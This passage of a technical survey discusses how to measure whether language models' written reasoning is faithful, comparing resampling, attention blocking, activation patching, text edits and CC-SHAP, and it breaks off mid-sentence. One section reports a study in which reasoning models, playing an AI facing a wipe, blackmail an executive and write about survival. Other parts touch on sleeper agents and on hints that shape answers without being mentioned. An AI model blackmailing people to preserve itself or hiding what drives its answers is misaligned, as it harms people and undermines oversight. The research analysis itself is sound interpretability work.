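Attention blocking highlights other sentences. Bogdan and colleagues report links from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, from 43 to 65, and from 32 to 46 and 59, but none involving sentence 13. They interpret the first three links as self-correction, in which the model flags an answer as doubtful, finds a conflict and resolves it.

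The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 may simply reflect that both mention leading zeros, since blocking attention to the first could make the phrase harder to predict in the second. The correction is also less clear-cut than the interpretation suggests, because the model calculates 20 again after sentence 66 and still has not settled on an answer in sentence 71.

### Why the measures can disagree

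Resampling measures the total effect of writing one sentence instead of another, including everything the model writes afterwards. A plan can therefore score highly even if the model never attends to it again. Once sentence 13 has led the model to write out the decimal conversion, the model can work from that text, so blocking attention to sentence 13 at that point might change little.

The opposite can happen with a calculation. If researchers cut the pen trace just before "3 boxes hold 36 pens", the model will probably write 36 again in almost every rollout. The filter keeps only replacements that differ, such as "She gives away 5 pens", but the model may then work out 36 in the next sentence. The answer is still 31, so the original sentence scores close to zero even if the model subtracted 5 from the 36 in that sentence. Attention blocking could detect that the model used the sentence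 this way.

Sentence 32 in the base-16 trace, which adds 6 to 419,424, is probably a case of this kind. Most rollouts from that point would presumably reach the same total, so resampling should show little effect, even though attention blocking links the sentence to the later check of the arithmetic.

Attention weights can be high in either case, or when the sentence has no effect on the answer, because reading them changes nothing.

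A low resampling score is therefore weak evidence that a sentence had no effect on the answer. A high score shows that the answer depended on what the model wrote at that point, but not that the sentence is accurate.

### Steps that return after removal

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) account for steps that reappear after resampling. They resample a sentence, search the new text for the closest match to the original, and resample again from there if the match is close enough. They repeat this until the content no longer returns. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience.

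They also revise the importance formula so that it uses only rollouts in which the content never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The researchers applied both measures to a test in which a model plays an AI system at a fictional company. The model learns from its emails that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

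Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their revised importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. The original importance measure showed no clear difference between the categories. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail.

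The result for plans is partly a product of how the measure is defined. A typical plan sentence proposes threatening to reveal the affair. If no similar sentence appears in a rollout, the rollout probably contains no plan for blackmail, so a different outcome is unsurprising. Because the revised formula selects rollouts by what happens after the replacement, it no longer compares only the effects of two sentences.

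This objection doesn't easily explain the near-zero score for statements about survival. But the prompt still contains the emails about the wipe after those statements are removed, and the model might act to preserve itself without writing that it is doing so. Macar and colleagues accept that a test based only on text can't settle whether self-preservation plays a role.

### Hand-written and model-written replacements

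Resampling also lets researchers change a trace with a sentence the model might have written itself. Macar and colleagues call such changes on-policy. To compare them with other edits, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative or otherwise interrupted the plan. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from other models or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they sampled continuations at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

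In the blackmail test and a similar one about whistleblowing, the first three kinds of insertion had small effects on average. The on-policy insertions had larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. In one trace, the researchers inserted the hand-written sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a remark about the executive's passcode, and the model carried on discussing his keycard.

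They also classified how the text changed immediately after each insertion, and repeated the experiment on mathematics problems:

| Source of inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changes | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changes | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
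| Hand-written | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Same model, same context | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the insertion but kept to its plan. On-policy sentences were the most likely to have some effect in the two decision tests but the least likely in mathematics, where hand-written sentences changed the plan more often. On-policy sentences in mathematics still scored slightly higher on a separate rating of effect size, at 3.84 out of 5 compared with 3.49 for hand-written ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

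The slides attribute the weak effect of other edits to error correction, in which the model treats the inserted text as irrelevant or not its own. Relevance may explain much of the difference. One on-policy sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to a far-fetched idea in the sentence before it, whereas "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. With the same preceding text, however, the on-policy sentence changed the plan in one printed example and had no effect in another.

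This is another reason not to treat an unchanged answer after a text edit as proof that the model doesn't use its reasoning. But edits that a model would not write itself don't always have weak effects, as the changed names in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup task showed. A changed name supplies information for the next step, whereas the model can continue as before after a general expression of doubt.

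### Moving hinted reasoning into an unhinted prompt

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study how a hint influences reasoning that never mentions it. They chose 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's opinion made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. For each question, they selected a trace that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt and supplied the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, generating 100 rollouts each time.

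The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", a real but biased process in which the hint affects many small choices. They also found that "Wait", which often marks a change of direction, appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint.

This adds detail to Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effect, which measured the influence of the whole text at once. But a gradual rise might appear even without a hint, because Macar and colleagues selected traces that ended in a particular answer, and a model is more likely to reach that answer the more of the trace it gets. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison. Like an indirect effect, the rise is also compatible with post-hoc reasoning.

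### The cost of resampling

The average trace in the study by Bogdan and colleagues has 144 sentences, so resampling each one 100 times takes about 14,400 rollouts. The total doesn't double, because the rollouts that keep one sentence also serve as those that replace the next. If each rollout is about half as long as the original trace, the model has to generate roughly 30 million tokens to score one trace, or 600 million for all 20. Blocking each sentence in turn takes 144 passes over the existing text, about 600,000 tokens, and the model generates no new text. Computing the attention weights takes only one pass.

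Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it requires, and they consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. In a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, they used a design that needs less computation. They generated 500 traces for each combination of CV and applicant name, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the applicant were among the sentences that most increased the rate of yes answers, by up to 7.5 percentage points. This design estimates the average effect of a kind of sentence, but not the effect of one sentence in a particular trace.

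*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes using a small classifier to predict a sentence's importance from the model's activations, which would avoid most of the rollouts. A classifier trained on resampling scores will also learn to give low scores to steps that the model used but would have written again anyway.

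## An addition experiment in which the intervention changes how the model computes

If a model's answer doesn't change after an edit, the model may just have dismissed the new text, as it may have done with some of the sentences Macar and colleagues inserted. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) examined this problem using simple addition in *Schrödinger’s CoT*. They conclude that editing a step can make a model stop relying on it, so a text edit may understate how much the step normally matters. Daniel Kang wrote the paper as a master's project at Brown University, and the group submitted it to COLM 2026, a conference on language models.

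### One sum and five steps

The main model is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The prompt asks it to add two three-digit numbers stepwise. Its natural traces differ a little in format, so Kang and colleagues built 256 traces with identical wording and different numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace first splits 435 into 400 + 30 + 5, then goes through five steps:

| Step | Text | Number changed before it | Counterfactual answer |
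|---|---|---|---|
| Summation 1 | 111 + 400 = 511 | 400 to 500 | 611 |
| Summation 2 | 511 + 30 = 541 | 511 to 611 | 641 |
| Summation 3 | 541 + 5 = 546 | 541 to 641 | 646 |
| Final 1 | So the sum is 546 | 546 to 646 | 646 |
| Final 2 | Output only "546" | 546 to 646 | 646 |

The first experiment changes one number in the text and tests what the model writes next. At Summation 2, for example, the model reads "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =". If it writes 641 rather than 541, it has used the altered number.

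The model gave the counterfactual answer 39.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the five steps. At Final 1 it just had to copy the previous step's total, yet it copied the altered total only about half the time. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that in the other half, the model had already determined its answer independently of the reasoning. That doesn't follow, because the text still contains "541 + 5", and the model could have worked out 546 from that.

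### Two copies of the same number

At Summation 2, the rate was only 21.1 per cent. But the trace contains 511 twice, once as the result of the first addition and once as the start of the second, and the edit changes only the second copy. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues try other combinations:

| Numbers changed | Counterfactual answer |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
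| Second 511 and the "111 + 400" just before it | 52.7% |
| Both instances of "111 + 400" and the first 511 | 19.5% |
| Both copies of 511 | 100% |

When the researchers change both copies, the text reads "111 + 400 = 611, 611 + 30 =". The first equation is false and the question still contains 435, but the model continues with 641 every time. When they change only one copy, whichever it is, the model usually gives the original answer. Kang and colleagues infer that the model uses another source to resolve the conflict between the copies, probably the original numbers in the question. They call this a clear case of justification, in which the model works out the partial sum from the answer it needs to reach.

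I read this result differently.

The model seems to rely on the question when its trace contains two versions of a number. An ordinary trace has no such conflict, and the 100 per cent rate suggests that a consistent trace very strongly influences the next number. Similarly, changing only the last statement of the total never altered the final output, while changing the last two altered it 99.2 per cent of the time. A researcher would therefore conclude that the model mostly ignores its reasoning after editing one copy, but that it mostly uses its reasoning after editing both.

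Counting only the most probable answer also hides some of the model's behaviour. At several steps, the original and counterfactual answers both had substantial probability in the same run. Kang and colleagues conclude that both ways of computing the number are often active at once, with one outweighing the other.

### What the model writes after an error

In the second experiment, the model continues freely after the edit. Kang and colleagues made 12 different edits to each of the 256 traces, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two people labelled 60 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072. The continuations in this table are invented and follow an edited trace that begins "111 + 435 = 111 + 500":

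| Category | Example of what follows | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "? Wait, 435 is 400 + 30 + 5" | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow Through | "+ 30 + 5", ending in 646 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | "− 65", ending in 546 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | "+ 30 + 5 = 646. So the sum is 546" | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Kang and colleagues treat Correction and Follow Through as signs of real reasoning, and Recovery and Override as signs that the model is justifying an answer it already has. Override fits that description well, since the answer contradicts the steps, but Recovery is less clear. To write "− 65", the model has to represent 435 as 500 − 65, but it does not need the total. It may just have split the second number in an unusual way after the edit ruled out the usual one.

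Kang and colleagues point out that corrections are also ambiguous. The model may have checked the local step and found it wrong, or it may have found that the step would not lead to an answer it had already computed.

The percentages are approximate. The 60 human-labelled continuations come from only five sums, and Kang and colleagues adjusted the judge's prompt until its labels matched the human ones on 57 of those same 60. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, show how much such labels can depend on the judge's prompt. They also edited a step and let the model continue, then sorted the results into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. Among continuations that ended in the right answer, the measured rate of silent bypass ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent across four versions of the prompt.

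Researchers using the mistakes test that Lanham and colleagues introduced would count an unchanged final answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. In this experiment, the final answer was right in about nine out of ten cases, but most of those traces openly corrected the error. Kang and colleagues add that the edit may cause the model to start an entirely new line of reasoning. Even a perfect description of how the model used the edited text wouldn't establish how it would have used the original.

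### Patching at different layers

So far, the model may have been reacting to an inconsistency in its text. Kang and colleagues next look for where in the model this reaction happens. They leave the text for 111 + 435 unchanged but replace the activation at the second 511 with one from the trace for a sum such as 111 + 535, where the correct partial sum is 611. They patch one layer at a time and record whether the model writes 641 or 541.

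Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the counterfactual answer, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original answer in place. Late patches probably fail for the same reason as in the lookup study. A patch in the first few layers is close to a text edit, so 611 still conflicts with the unchanged 511.

Kang and colleagues propose that the early layers compare the number with its context and mark it as suspect if it doesn't fit. A patch at about layer 5 or later would replace the activation after this check, so the model would treat 611 as an ordinary number. They also patched every layer up to a chosen one and got a similar pattern, which counts against the idea that middle-layer patches succeed only because they leave the lower layers unchanged.

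But the result may not depend on any mark. By layer 5, the activation at 611 in the other trace may already contain information from the first 611 and from the question, both of which support 611. Copying that activation would transfer all this information at once, so the patch would resemble changing both copies in the text, which worked every time. The early layers would be combining copies of a number rather than checking for errors.

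One experiment gives some support to the idea of a mark. Kang and colleagues used a vector that earlier researchers had found to increase backtracking, and they treat this vector as a direction for "doubt". When they subtracted it at layer 12 after the text edit, the counterfactual rate rose from 21.1 to 56.6 per cent. Adding the vector lowered the rate, and subtracting random vectors of similar size made little difference.

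However, the average difference between edited and unedited activations was small, and its direction was almost unrelated to the doubt vector. Reducing doubt may make the model more likely to use any number, whether or not the edit had raised doubt. Kang and colleagues consider this experiment inconclusive.

### Attention patterns from other sums

In the fourth experiment, Kang and colleagues tested whether the edit changes where the model gets its information. They recorded the attention weights on 20 other sums, once with ordinary traces and once with traces edited at the same step. They then made the model use these weights on the 256 edited traces. The heads still compute their value vectors from the edited text, so they can pass on 611, but the recorded weights determine how much each token contributes.

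At Summation 2, the results were:

| Attention weights | Counterfactual answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own, after the edit | 21.1% |
| Recorded on other edited traces | 14.7% |
| Recorded on other unedited traces | 73.3% |

Only the weights recorded from unedited traces raised the rate at which the model followed the edit. If freezing the weights had worked merely by disrupting the model, the other recorded weights should have raised it too. This suggests that the model takes much of its information from the second 511 in normal runs, and less when that number conflicts with the rest of the text. If so, the ordinary text edit understates the model's reliance on the step, because the edit itself causes the model to use the step less.

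The main weakness is that freezing attention combines weights from an unedited trace with an edited number, which puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. The control only partly fixes this, because attention weights from edited traces fit an edited trace better than weights from unedited traces do.

The disruption can be serious at other steps. At Final 1, both kinds of frozen weights lowered the counterfactual rate below that of the plain text edit. At Summation 1, weights from edited traces led the model to write seemingly random numbers close to the two expected answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that freezing damages the computation because the weights and the contents come from different runs. They report that weights from unedited traces generally raised the counterfactual rate. However, they chose Summation 2 for the main analysis, and most other steps showed weaker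 effects in the patching experiment.

They also could not identify a simple change in attention. The shift involved many heads and varied from sum to sum, so they have not shown that particular heads attend less to the edited number.

Bürger and colleagues freeze a different part of the model, the keys and values it stored for the reasoning under the original prompt, so that they can change a fact in the prompt without changing the reasoning. Keeping the same reasoning text isn't enough, because the model recomputes the activations at every reasoning token after reading the new prompt, and the changed fact can influence the answer through them. Some of the direct effect that Zaman and Srivastava calculated by adding a hint above unchanged reasoning may also have passed through the reasoning's activations.

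### Whether the model detects the edit

Kang and colleagues write that the model "notices" the intervention, but it could produce their results just by responding to a contradiction, without being able to tell that someone has altered its text.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested the stronger ability directly. They gave four large reasoning models traces from science and mathematics questions, half of them altered, and asked whether anyone had changed the text. The models usually did only slightly better than chance, and often the difference wasn't reliable, even when the second half of the trace was missing. They performed at chance when they weren't warned that changes were possible. When told that someone had inserted one irrelevant step, they located it between 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time on one set of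 questions, but almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step.

This is consistent with the addition results. Napa and colleagues never changed a number in a calculation, where a false equation is easy to check. They also measured what models could report, and a model could change its attention in response to a mismatch without being able to report any tampering. Still, their results suggest that this reaction may be uncommon when the edit fits smoothly into the text.

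The addition task also makes it unusually easy for the model to switch to another source for its answer. When it isn't asked for steps, GPT-OSS-20B gives the total without meaningful working, so it always has another way to find the answer. Kang and colleagues chose addition partly because this leaves open whether the model uses its steps. They suspect that similar side effects can occur on harder problems, because each step is still easy.

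The evidence from other settings is limited. Kang and colleagues repeated the text edits with two other prompts and with DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In those settings, most steps led almost exclusively to one answer, either the counterfactual or the original, and the DeepSeek model followed the edits much more often. They found a similar layer pattern for GPT-OSS-20B with no special instructions, but report no patching results for the DeepSeek model.

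### Backup routes

Researchers had already found that models can compensate for an intervention, as with the backup heads described earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes another example, the "hydra effect", in which researchers remove one pathway and the behaviour stays the same because other pathways make up for the loss. The paper treats this as overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient to produce the same result.

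There is also evidence of something similar in written reasoning. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* cites a 2023 experiment in which Gao changed a number in GPT models' reasoning by up to 3, and some of the models still solved the arithmetic word problems.

Kang and colleagues see two differences between their result and the earlier work on backup mechanisms. First, a small error was enough to cause the switch, without anyone disabling a component. Second, the switch affects whether the explanation is faithful. When a backup head takes over from another head, the user sees no difference, but if the model stops using the written 511 and returns to the question, its text no longer describes how it got the next number.

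However, in an unedited run, the written 511 and the numbers in the question both lead to 541, and the model may use both. This overdetermination complicates the idea of normal reliance, because no edit to one of them can establish how much each contributed. Interventions can also overstate reliance by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Kang and colleagues mention this risk in their discussion of earlier work, and it applies to their own middle-layer patches, which may make the model depend on the second 511 more than usual.

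### Why the lookup study points the other way

In the lookup study by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, editing the text produced the counterfactual answer more often than patching did (88.2 versus 76.9 per cent). In the addition experiment, patching the middle layers was more effective than editing the text. The results may have reversed partly because the lookup patches probably didn't fully replace the step.

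The text edits differ even more. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane scored the final answer after the model had continued freely. The closest equivalent in the addition experiment is the Follow Through rate, which was at most 11.7 per cent.

The difference may depend on whether the model can derive the answer independently. GPT-OSS-20B can add 111 and 435 whatever the trace contains, so it can reject a false step and still finish. Qwen3-4B would have to follow a chain of invented names without writing them down. That may be too hard, so it continues from whatever name is in the text. If so, text edits would understate how much a model relies on its written steps mainly when it can reach the answer another way.

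Jia and Mu provide some support. They tested Gemma-2-9B only on problems it had solved correctly before the edit. After they changed a number or an operation in the reasoning, the final answer was wrong in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but in 64.5 per cent on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems. When they used the same kinds of verbal edits on two other sets of questions, the error rate was also higher on the harder set, at 41 per cent compared with 22 per cent.

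Those figures could have other explanations. A harder problem gives the model more chances to make an unrelated mistake after the edit. The kind of edit also seems to matter more than Jia and Mu suggest in their summary, because verbal edits to multi-step arithmetic led to wrong answers in less than a quarter of cases.

The lookup study fits the hypothesis poorly. All the facts stay in the prompt, so the model could start again from the question, which should be easiest when there are only two lookups. Yet the model followed text edits most often on those questions, perhaps because final steps make up a large share of the steps in short chains.

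Either training or format could explain the difference. The lookup prompt required a fixed sequence of numbered steps, which left little room for a remark such as "Wait", while GPT-OSS-20B could write in any format. Jia and Mu found that a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model generally carried errors forward less often than Gemma and was less affected by difficulty.

A fair test would use one model and one format for both tasks. The researcher would first record which problems the model can solve without written reasoning, then edit a step in every trace. If the hypothesis is right, the model should follow the edits mainly on problems it could not solve unaided, whether they involve numbers or names.

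## Checking the measures on models whose reasoning is known

Patching changed more answers than text editing in the addition experiment and fewer in the lookup study. Neither study could show which method was more accurate, because nobody knew how the models had reached their answers. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) had already argued more broadly, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that tests based on a model's outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare one output with another, such as the answers before and after an edit.

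A model's outputs can agree with each other even if it produces its answers and explanations through different internal processes. Parcalabescu and Frank mention the extreme case of a sleeper agent, a model whose text could be perfectly consistent despite its hidden behaviour. They therefore call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also point out that a model could contradict itself while using the same parameters for its answer and its explanation. If so, failing a consistency test doesn't prove that the two came from different processes.

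Some of the tests measure more than the label "self-consistency" suggests. An answer of 41 after the edit to the pen trace gives some coarse information about the process. The objection is stronger against tests that only check whether an explanation mentions something. For instance, Parcalabescu and Frank note that a model can't be expected to mention a hint it doesn't recognise.

The existing tests gave widely different results on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The tests can't all be measuring the same property, but a researcher can't tell from these results which of them, if any, measures faithfulness.

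### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank propose an alternative, CC-SHAP, which compares how much each token of the prompt contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It needs no edits designed to trick the model. They reason that a faithful explanation should draw on the same parts of the prompt as the answer does.

They measure contributions with Shapley values, which come from game theory. For a prompt of N tokens, let val(S) be the probability of the model's output when it sees only the tokens in the subset S. The Shapley value of token j is

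φ(j) = (1/N) × the sum, over every subset S that leaves out j, of [val(S with j) − val(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

where |S| is the number of tokens in S and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. In other words, it is the average change in probability from adding the token, over every order in which the tokens could be added.

In a simplified version of the pen problem, "3 boxes of 12" and "gives away 5" each count as one token. The probability of 31 might be 0.05 with neither, 0.15 with only the boxes, 0.10 with only the gift and 0.90 with both. Adding the boxes first raises the probability by 0.10, and adding them second raises it by 0.80, so their value is the average, 0.45. The gift's value, calculated the same way, is 0.40. The two values add up to 0.85, the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.90.

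A prompt of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank draw a random sample of 201. They repeat the calculation for each token of the explanation, combine the results, and measure how closely the prompt tokens' contributions to the explanation match their contributions to the answer.

CC-SHAP could detect some unacknowledged hints without a judge. If the teacher's opinion accounts for most of the contribution to the answer 29 but hardly any of the contribution to the explanation, the patterns differ and the score is low. But if the opinion also led the model to write "3 boxes hold 34 pens", it contributes to both, so the patterns match and the trace scores well even though it never mentions the teacher.

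Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, and only a small step closer to faithfulness. They could compare it with other tests but not with the model's actual reasoning.

### Two edited models with the same answer

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) try to create cases where the right verdict is known. They make two versions of a model that should give the same answer for different reasons.

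The researchers edit two versions of a model so that Berlin is the capital of France in one and London is in the other. When asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both versions should answer "No". The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version but not the second, and the reverse is true of the explanation that names London. The researchers then give both explanations to the Berlin version and score each with a faithfulness measure. A good measure scores the Berlin explanation higher.

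Diagnosticity is the share of explanation pairs in which a measure scores the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one, counting each tie as half. A measure that gets 60 pairs right, 20 wrong and ties on 20 has a diagnosticity of 0.70. Random scores would give 0.5.

In the main experiment, the edit is just a sentence added to the prompt, such as "New Fact: Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling." This is called in-context editing. The explanations are synthetic, meaning that the researchers prepared them in advance so that they would reflect the altered facts. There are four tasks:

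- Fact-checking asks whether a true fact is true, after two different edits that each make the answer "No".
- The analogy task asks, for example, which country completes "Tokyo is to Japan like Yaoundé is to". In one version of the model Osaka is Japan's capital, so the analogy has to rest on Tokyo being a city in Japan.
- Object counting asks how many items in a list belong to a category. Of a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit, two are fruits, and there are still two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture.
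- Multi-hop reasoning uses 200 questions that need several facts. One asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. The answer stays the same whether Genghis Khan had seven children or eleven.

Zaman and Srivastava tested six measures. Four use the text edits from Lanham and colleagues but score how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. The fifth is CC-SHAP, which appears twice because it also works on post-hoc explanations (here, those the model gives after its answer). The sixth, simulatability, measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer.

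| Measure | Qwen, facts | Qwen, analogy | Qwen, counting | Qwen, multi-hop | Gemma, facts | Gemma, analogy | Gemma, counting | Gemma, multi-hop | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.893 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.585 | 29 of 32 |
| Early answering | 0.756 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.468 | 0.838 | 0.859 | 0.724 | 0.435 | 18 of 32 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.614 | 0.542 | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.402 | 13 of 32 |
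| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.318 | 0.539 | 0.442 | 0.598 | 0.939 | 0.506 | 0.488 | 12 of 32 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.535 | 0.425 | 0.448 | 0.525 | 0.430 | 0.385 | 0.525 | 8 of 32 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 | 0.345 | 0.551 | 0.438 | 0.540 | 0.898 | 0.466 | 0.658 | 5 of 8 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.507 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 3 of 8 |

The models are Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The last column counts how often a measure beat another measure of the same group on the same task and model. The filler tokens measure did best overall and was the only one reliably above 0.5 in all eight columns. Even its score of 0.828 means it rated the wrong explanation as more faithful in about one pair in six. Most of the other measures were close to chance on several tasks, and some tended to rate the unfaithful explanation as more faithful.

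### How the scoring rules changed the ranking

An earlier version of the paper reported very different results. Filler tokens scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma. Paraphrasing beat the baseline in five of its eight measurements, and no measure beat it on multi-hop reasoning. Between the two versions, Zaman and Srivastava changed how they treat ties and calculate a change in confidence.

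The earlier version counted a tie as a failure. This greatly lowers the score of a binary measure, which can only pass or fail an explanation and so usually gives both members of a pair the same score. On the analogy task with Qwen, the binary form of paraphrasing scored 0.025 under the old rule and 0.501 under the new one. If nothing else changed, about 95 per cent of the pairs were ties and the rest were split almost evenly between successes and failures.

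The new rule removes the penalty for ties, but binary measures still do badly. For a binary measure, the definition simplifies to

diagnosticity = 0.5 + (pass rate of faithful explanations − pass rate of unfaithful ones) / 2

With Qwen, the binary filler test scored 0.500 on fact-checking, so faithful and unfaithful explanations passed equally often. On object counting it scored 0.444, so faithful explanations passed about 11 percentage points less often than unfaithful ones. Averaging over more traces can't fix this, because the average pass rates themselves don't separate the two groups.

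A likely reason is that the added fact, like a planted hint, stays in the prompt when the researchers replace the explanation, so the answer often stays the same. The model's confidence in that answer may still change, and the continuous score detects this. This matters for Zaman and Srivastava's later defence of reasoning that fails the hint test, because that defence relied partly on a binary filler test.

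The later version also takes into account the direction of the shift. The earlier version used the absolute change in confidence, so a rise counted as much as a fall. In one object-counting example, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.85 after the explanation and 0.95 after filler. The absolute change, about 0.1, would count in favour of the explanation. The later version scores it as −0.11 (the printed probabilities are rounded), because replacing the explanation with filler made the model more confident.

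Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that this choice has a significant effect on the results. It can even change which explanation scores higher. In an invented example, the model's confidence is 0.99 after the faithful explanation, 0.60 after the unfaithful one and 0.95 after filler. The absolute changes from filler are 0.04 and 0.35, so the unfaithful explanation scores higher, but the signed changes are 0.04 and −0.35, so the faithful one does. Reversals like this could explain most of Gemma's increase from 0.280 to 0.893.

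The signed version is easier to defend, since an explanation that lowers the model's confidence in its answer is hardly a good account of why it gave that answer. But the ranking of the measures isn't settled, because it depends so much on whether the sign is kept.

### What the filler score detects

The signed score has an odd consequence for filler tokens, because replacing the explanations with dots makes the two prompts in a pair nearly identical. In the main version, three dots replace each character, so the prompts differ only in the number of dots. In another version, a single "..." replaces the whole explanation, so the prompts are identical.

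Suppose that, on the Satchel Paige prompt, the model gives the answer "No" a probability of 0.96 after the faithful explanation and 0.90 after the unfaithful one. If the probability after filler is 0.70, the scores are 0.26 and 0.20. If it is 0.10, they are 0.86 and 0.80. The faithful explanation scores 0.06 higher in both cases, because the same filler probability is subtracted from both. As long as both explanations lead to the same answer, the comparison depends only on which one gives that answer a higher probability.

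The published results fit this. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the single-sequence version with dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks. With Qwen, the score was 0.948 on fact-checking and 0.786 on the analogy task for all five symbols. Scores varied slightly between symbols on other tasks, perhaps because the two explanations sometimes led to different answers.

On this benchmark, the filler test mostly detects whether the model is more confident after an explanation that agrees with its prompt than after one that conflicts with it. A researcher could get almost the same result without filler. But in practice, researchers use the test to compare different questions or models, where the confidence after filler does not cancel out. The benchmark gives little evidence that the test works for those comparisons.

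Paraphrasing may do badly for the opposite reason. Its score is 1 minus the fall in confidence, so high confidence after the original explanation tends to lower the score. In a comparison of three sizes of Qwen, the filler-token and paraphrasing scores were on opposite sides of 0.5 in eight of twelve cases. For the largest model on object counting, filler tokens scored 0.903 and paraphrasing scored 0.137.

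The helper model that made the edits was also weak. In the one paraphrasing example Zaman and Srivastava print, the helper rewords the explanation and then adds its own statement of the answer. To add mistakes, they prompted the helper to replace a word with its opposite so that the text "makes no sense anymore", and one explanation became "Tokyo is a city in desert". Lanham and colleagues aimed for plausible mistakes, so the low scores for adding mistakes may not apply to their version of the test.

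Early answering had a similar problem. The researchers kept the first third of the characters, even when the cut fell inside a word. One explanation ended at "Satchel Paige profess", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.96 to 0.05. When they cut at more natural places, the gap between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on every task except the analogies.

### Whether the edits took hold

The Satchel Paige example also raises a doubt about the benchmark. The prompt still contained the false fact that he plays hurling, which should have been enough for the answer "No". Either the cut text misled the model, or the added fact had little influence without an explanation that repeated it. In the second case, the researchers would not know the model's reasoning.

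To check whether their edits had worked, Zaman and Srivastava compared how predictable the two explanations in each pair were to the model. The faithful one should be more predictable. It was in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the added facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. If an edit failed, the explanation labelled faithful may not be the faithful one, so the analogy scores mean little. CC-SHAP's analogy scores of 0.939 with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen are therefore not evidence for or against it.

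A high result on this check is weaker evidence than it looks, because the faithful explanation often repeats the added sentence almost word for word. Repeated text is easy to predict whether or not the model uses it to reach the answer.

In fact-checking, an unedited model that knows the fact would answer "Yes", so an answer of "No" suggests that the edit had an effect. The other three tasks lack this safeguard because the researchers chose edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, a model could count two fruits using its original knowledge and ignore the edit.

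Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, a method that changes facts in the model's weights. With Qwen, it worked better than in-context editing on analogies and object counting but much worse on fact-checking. They also replaced the synthetic explanations with ones that the edited models wrote themselves. These often failed to reflect the edit on the analogy and counting tasks. The results for the two highest-ranked measures were:

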